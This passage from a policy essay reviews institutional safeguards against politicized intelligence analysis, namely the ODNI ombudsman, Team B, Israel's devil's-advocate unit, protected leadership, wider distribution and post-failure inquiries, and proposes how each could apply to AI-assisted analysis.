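The 2004 law also created an ombudsman to whom analysts can complain about bias or political pressure. The ombudsman can counsel them, arbitrate, make recommendations and start an inquiry. Zulauf, who held the post from 2018 to 2021, recalls in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (Zulauf, 2021) that the analysts who complained in 2020 had first gone to their managers, but almost none got a satisfactory response. They then went to the ombudsmen in their own agencies, and three of those ombudsmen came to him.

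Zulauf's report of January 6, 2021 found politicization "from above and below". From above, political appointees had altered or delayed warnings about Russia. The most serious case was a set of talking points in March 2020 that misrepresented what the agencies thought. Zulauf found no one who admitted to writing them. From below, China analysts were reluctant to bring their work forward because they did not want it to support administration policies they disagreed with. The CIA managers who tried to stop the dissenting memo also applied pressure from below.

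Part of the trouble was that the council had published a guide to terms for Russian influence in 2017 but had none for China, so the two groups of analysts used "influence" and "interference" differently. Policymakers noticed that similar activities got different treatment and began to ask hard questions. An AI system would be easier to test for this inconsistency, because staff could swap the countries' names in a set of reports and see whether the system's labels changed.

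Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket when he accused Ratcliffe and other leaders of violating the law. Ratcliffe did not fire him and sent out the report unchanged. Both Ratcliffe and his successor, Avril Haines, accepted its recommendations, which included more training and a ban on intimidating dissenters behind the scenes.

The inquiry was therefore completed despite pressure from the top, but it came too late to correct what leaders had heard before the election. The administration had only two weeks left, which may have made it easier to release the report. Readers then drew opposite lessons from it. A *New York Times* headline blamed the Trump administration, while the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies* blamed the analysts. Ratcliffe cited politicization of the China reporting in his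 own statement, according to The Washington Times (2021).

The ombudsman's position is also weak. He reports to a deputy director inside ODNI, so the people he investigates may be his superiors. He did not interview Richard Grenell, the acting director who had held up the May memo for weeks, because Grenell had left and was outside his authority. *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity*, a 2020 section of the U.S. Code, gives the CIA its own ombudsman, but the CIA's director appoints that person. The same law requires a yearly staff survey on objectivity, which can at least reveal a problem that no single analyst dares to report.

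An AI system will not usually complain when an official changes its estimate, but the ombudsman could use its records to find some changes without a complaint. Suppose officials altered the AI's judgment in 20 of a year's 1,000 briefings. If the ombudsman compared 50 random briefings with the system's original output, each altered briefing would have a 5% chance of being in the sample, and the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A program could compare all 1,000, though a person would still have to decide which changes were legitimate. The records would also show who had written an instruction, which Zulauf could not establish for the March talking points.

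### Competing teams

In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet strategic weapons. It proposed that outside experts study the same secret data and write a rival estimate. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the idea off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976. The exercise became known as Team B, although there were three outside teams. Two worked on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives.

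The main official review is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The committee thought outside criticism was legitimate and found that the technical teams had contributed constructively. But it concluded that choosing the objectives team's members from only one part of the range of expert opinion had "predetermined" the outcome. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious outsiders. Garbled, one-sided details then leaked to the press.

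Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends Team B for exposing bad habits, such as assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans and looking at each weapon in isolation. Team B could be right about these habits even if its own conclusions were wrong.

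The committee did not try to judge who was right, but Soviet archives later allowed a partial check. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) examined missile accuracy, which Team B had also assessed and which analysts measure by the radius within which half of the warheads land. For the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads, the agencies estimated about 470 meters before Team B's challenge and generally assumed about 400 meters after it. The Soviet records give 650 to 700 meters, so the revised estimate was further from the truth.

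The difference matters because a warhead has to land close to a missile silo to destroy it. Suppose it must land within 400 meters. If the shots scatter evenly in all directions, following a bell curve, the chance of success is 1 − 0.5^((400/r)²), where r is the accuracy radius:

| Source of the figure | Accuracy radius | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies before Team B | 470 m | 39% |
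| Agencies after Team B | 400 m | 50% |
| Soviet records | 700 m | 20% |

Podvig calls the change from 470 to 400 meters small in itself, but later overestimates added to it. In his reconstruction, the agencies credited Soviet missiles with an ability to destroy American silos that the missiles barely reached a decade later, in 1991. He also found that Soviet planners had chosen to protect their missiles so they could retaliate after an attack. That counts against the objectives team's view that Moscow sought the ability to strike first and win, although missile data alone cannot establish what leaders intended.

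An agency could set up a rival AI team in minutes, using different models or different instructions. It could as quickly predetermine the result by telling the second team to argue that the threat is worse. Someone with no stake in the answer should choose the models and write the instructions, and should cover the range of serious views. Afterwards the agency should score both teams on whatever can be checked rather than on how well they argue, because a language model would be good at debate, as the outsiders of 1976 were.

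### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, did not expect the war that Egypt and Syria started in October 1973. Afterward, it set up an office to argue against its own assessments. Kuperwasser describes the staff as experienced officers whom the analysts respected. Their memos went directly to the office of Aman's head and to all major decision makers. They also wrote papers on sudden changes for the worse that the rest of the defense establishment considered unlikely.

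By 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell. Its head still challenged the accepted view that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza, arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that he sent this argument to all senior decision makers on September 21 and 26. He repeated it at a conference on the 26th and in front of Aman's head on the 27th, ten days before Hamas attacked on October 7.

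This account relies on a letter he wrote two months after the attack, but others could check it because he gave dates and said the notes had circulated widely. If the account is accurate, the unit did what its founders wanted and leaders still did not act. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger staff would have persuaded them.

Officers also rejected warnings from lower ranks. A sergeant wrote that Hamas was practicing a real plan of attack, and a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary. The army has since dismissed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who allegedly called such warnings "completely imaginary" (Swan, 2026, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*). The officer argues that the army is punishing him for broader failures (Ganot, 2026, *'Targeted killing'*).

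A unit that exists to disagree has a particular problem with credibility. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an attack in any month, and the unit warns before every real attack but also in 30% of quiet months. After a warning, the chance of an attack is:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30) ≈ 6%

The warning triples the estimated risk to about 6%, so about 15 out of 16 such warnings will be wrong. If the unit warned in only 5% of quiet months, the risk after a warning would be 29%. Leaders who know that the unit's job is to contradict may discount its warning too heavily, even though a 6% risk can be enough to justify more troops on the border. Knowing how often the unit's earlier warnings had come true would help them.

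INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a history of the unit, reports that the unit also worked better when Aman's head trusted the person running it. Its influence therefore depended on the official whose assessments it was supposed to challenge.

Israel also had backup sources of analysis. After 1973 the regional military commands, the foreign ministry, and the Mossad and Shin Bet intelligence services all set up or expanded their own analysis. But the Mossad and Shin Bet offered little analysis of threats from Gaza, and the army's Southern Command had stopped assessing the possibility of an invasion. Using several AI models would leave the same gap if nobody asked any of them about a particular threat.

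AI could do some of this work well, such as writing a challenge to every major judgment and repeatedly raising threats that leaders have stopped worrying about. According to INSS, Aman's critics often found its assessments too vague to attack, but an estimate of 70% by June 30 is specific enough to challenge. However, decision makers ignored even a few warnings from one respected office, so they would probably ignore a hundred from an AI. An agency should send up only the strongest challenges and publish the challenger's track record alongside them.

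### Leaders who are hard to remove

Lord Butler's inquiry into British intelligence on Iraqi weapons also recommended that the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee be someone who had dealt with ministers in a very senior role and was demonstrably beyond influence, and so probably in their last post. An official who expects no further promotion has less reason to please a prime minister.

There seems to have been no public test of whether such a chair would resist determined pressure. The American experience of 2025 suggests that this safeguard is limited, because someone in their last post can still be removed from it. Mike Collins, the council's acting head, kept the finding on Venezuela intact without much protection, but agencies can't rely on always finding someone as determined.

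An AI model's settings need protection, so an agency could require two offices to approve any change to the model's standing instructions. When it replaces a model, it could run the old and new ones side by side for three months and report large differences in their analysis to the intelligence committees in Congress. The official who evaluates the models would still need the kind of protection Butler had in mind.

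### Wider distribution

Leaders find it harder to suppress a judgment that other people have also received. American intelligence estimates therefore go to several departments and to the intelligence committees in Congress. This distribution helped preserve the dissents on Iraq.

But readers cannot tell from a finished document how officials produced it. Bill Evanina, a senior counterintelligence official, delivered the opening statement that accompanied the misleading talking points of March 2020. He told Zulauf that he had assumed the assessments were the agencies' agreed view, because ODNI officials had presented them to him that way. Policymakers probably did not know about the disputes behind the products they read.

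Distributing a finding can also put its authors at risk. The pressure to rewrite the Venezuela finding began days after *The New York Times* reported it. In 1978 Hart wanted estimates to stay highly classified so that presidents would get advice from people who did not fear the political consequences. He suggested that the government regularly release information for public debate instead of relying on leaks.

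For AI analysis, each recipient should get the same saved answer, along with the question, the model version and the date. If departments each ask their own question, they may not notice that they are discussing different judgments. Legislators would have a much stronger check if their staff could rerun the system on the same documents, though the staff would then need access to some of the most closely held files.

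### Review after the event

Most of the safeguards above came from inquiries, but governments often adopt only some of an inquiry's recommendations. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the 1973 failure, advised Israel's prime minister to appoint an intelligence adviser who would present a unified view. According to Kuperwasser, the agencies opposed this and indicated that they would isolate any such adviser. Prime ministers did not want a go-between either. Roll, in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?*, blames institutional resistance and politicians' lack of resolve for the limited results of Israel's repeated reviews.

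Studying a failure does not ensure that people will avoid repeating it. Milshtein (2026) argues in *50 years and one day* that groupthink, contempt for the enemy and overconfidence in technology returned before October 7, 2023, even though Israelis had studied the 1973 surprise attack for decades. *October 7th massacre* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that Roni Numa, a general who investigated the 2023 failure, also blames reliance on technology.

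People can also learn a lesson too narrowly. The Israeli army was poorly prepared for Hamas's tunnels in 2014, so it concentrated on tunnels. After heavy rocket fire in 2021, it moved intelligence staff to studying rockets. That left three people in the Gaza Division to study Hamas's ground forces, which then carried out the attack in 2023. In the United States, Zulauf thought some analysts in 2020 remembered the Iraq war so well that they resisted pressure too hard and lost some objectivity.

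It also matters who investigates a failure. In 2024 Hanauer and Connell noted that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had refused to create an independent commission, while the army reviewed its own failures. Herzi Halevi, who led the army during the attack, has called for a state commission, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*.

AI should make reviews more precise, because investigators can rerun a saved system as it was on the day before the attack and see what a missing report would have changed. But developers could also learn too narrow a lesson. Suppose a system forecasts a 2% chance of an attack, the attack happens, and developers retrain the system to forecast 10% in every similar case. If the true rate is still 2%, the system would seem more alert but give leaders less accurate forecasts, with its expected Brier score worsening from about 0.020 to 0.026.

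### Rules and leaders who ignore them

In her 2026 article, Curlee proposes that Congress put the analytic standards into law in a form Congress can enforce. A director could still recall or substantially revise a product, but would have to give written reasons to the intelligence committees and preserve any dissents. She would give the ombudsman an inspector general's protections and a direct line to those committees. The government could remove the ombudsman only after giving written notice.

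Congress would also receive written notice and an independent review by the ombudsman when the government removed the council's chair or one of its senior officers. Another proposal would require published intelligence documents to state their date and the office that produced them, and a further one would make an appeals panel's decisions on security clearances binding.

These rules would address weaknesses that the ombudsman's report and the Venezuela firings exposed. But an ombudsman who answers to Congress would depend on committees with their own partisan interests, and both parties found something to use in Zulauf's report. A director who had to explain every substantial revision might also hesitate to correct bad work.

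Curlee acknowledges doubts that any reform could restrain an administration willing to bend the law. In January 2025, for example, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Any new law would also need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

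The objection is strongest against rules meant to protect people's jobs and weaker against rules that create records, because breaking a record-keeping rule can leave evidence for a court, a legislator or a later government. Zulauf could prove his case with emails that officials had written months earlier. Congress could extend Curlee's rule on written reasons to cover changing an AI model's standing instructions or replacing the model. A leader could still ignore the model's analysis, but would find it harder to pretend that the analysis had supported his decision.

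| Safeguard | Hardest test | Result | Use for AI analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic standards | Election intelligence, 2020 | Graders missed politicization in the editing | Good for checking drafts, if the checker can see every version and someone scores the forecasts |
| Recorded dissent | Iraq's aluminum tubes, 2002 | The sound judgment survived, but few people read the reasons | Cheap to keep; the briefer must say why the sources disagree |
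| Ombudsman | Zulauf's report, 2021 | Came out unchanged, but after the election | Can compare briefings with original outputs without waiting for a complaint |
| Competing teams | Team B, 1976 | One team's membership predetermined its result, and a key estimate got worse | Useful if a neutral person picks the teams and someone scores them |
| Devil's advocate | Hamas attack, 2023 | Warned leaders, who did not act | Can challenge every judgment, but leaders will read only a few challenges |
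| Protected leadership | Venezuela finding, 2025 | The finding stood, and its leaders lost their jobs | Protect the model's settings and the people who evaluate it |
| Wider distribution | Iraq, 2002; Venezuela, 2025 | Harder to bury a judgment, but authors were exposed | Send everyone the same saved answer and let legislators' staff rerun it |
| Review after the event | Israel, 1973 to 2023 | Partly adopted reforms did not prevent another surprise | Can rerun the original system, if the agency kept it |
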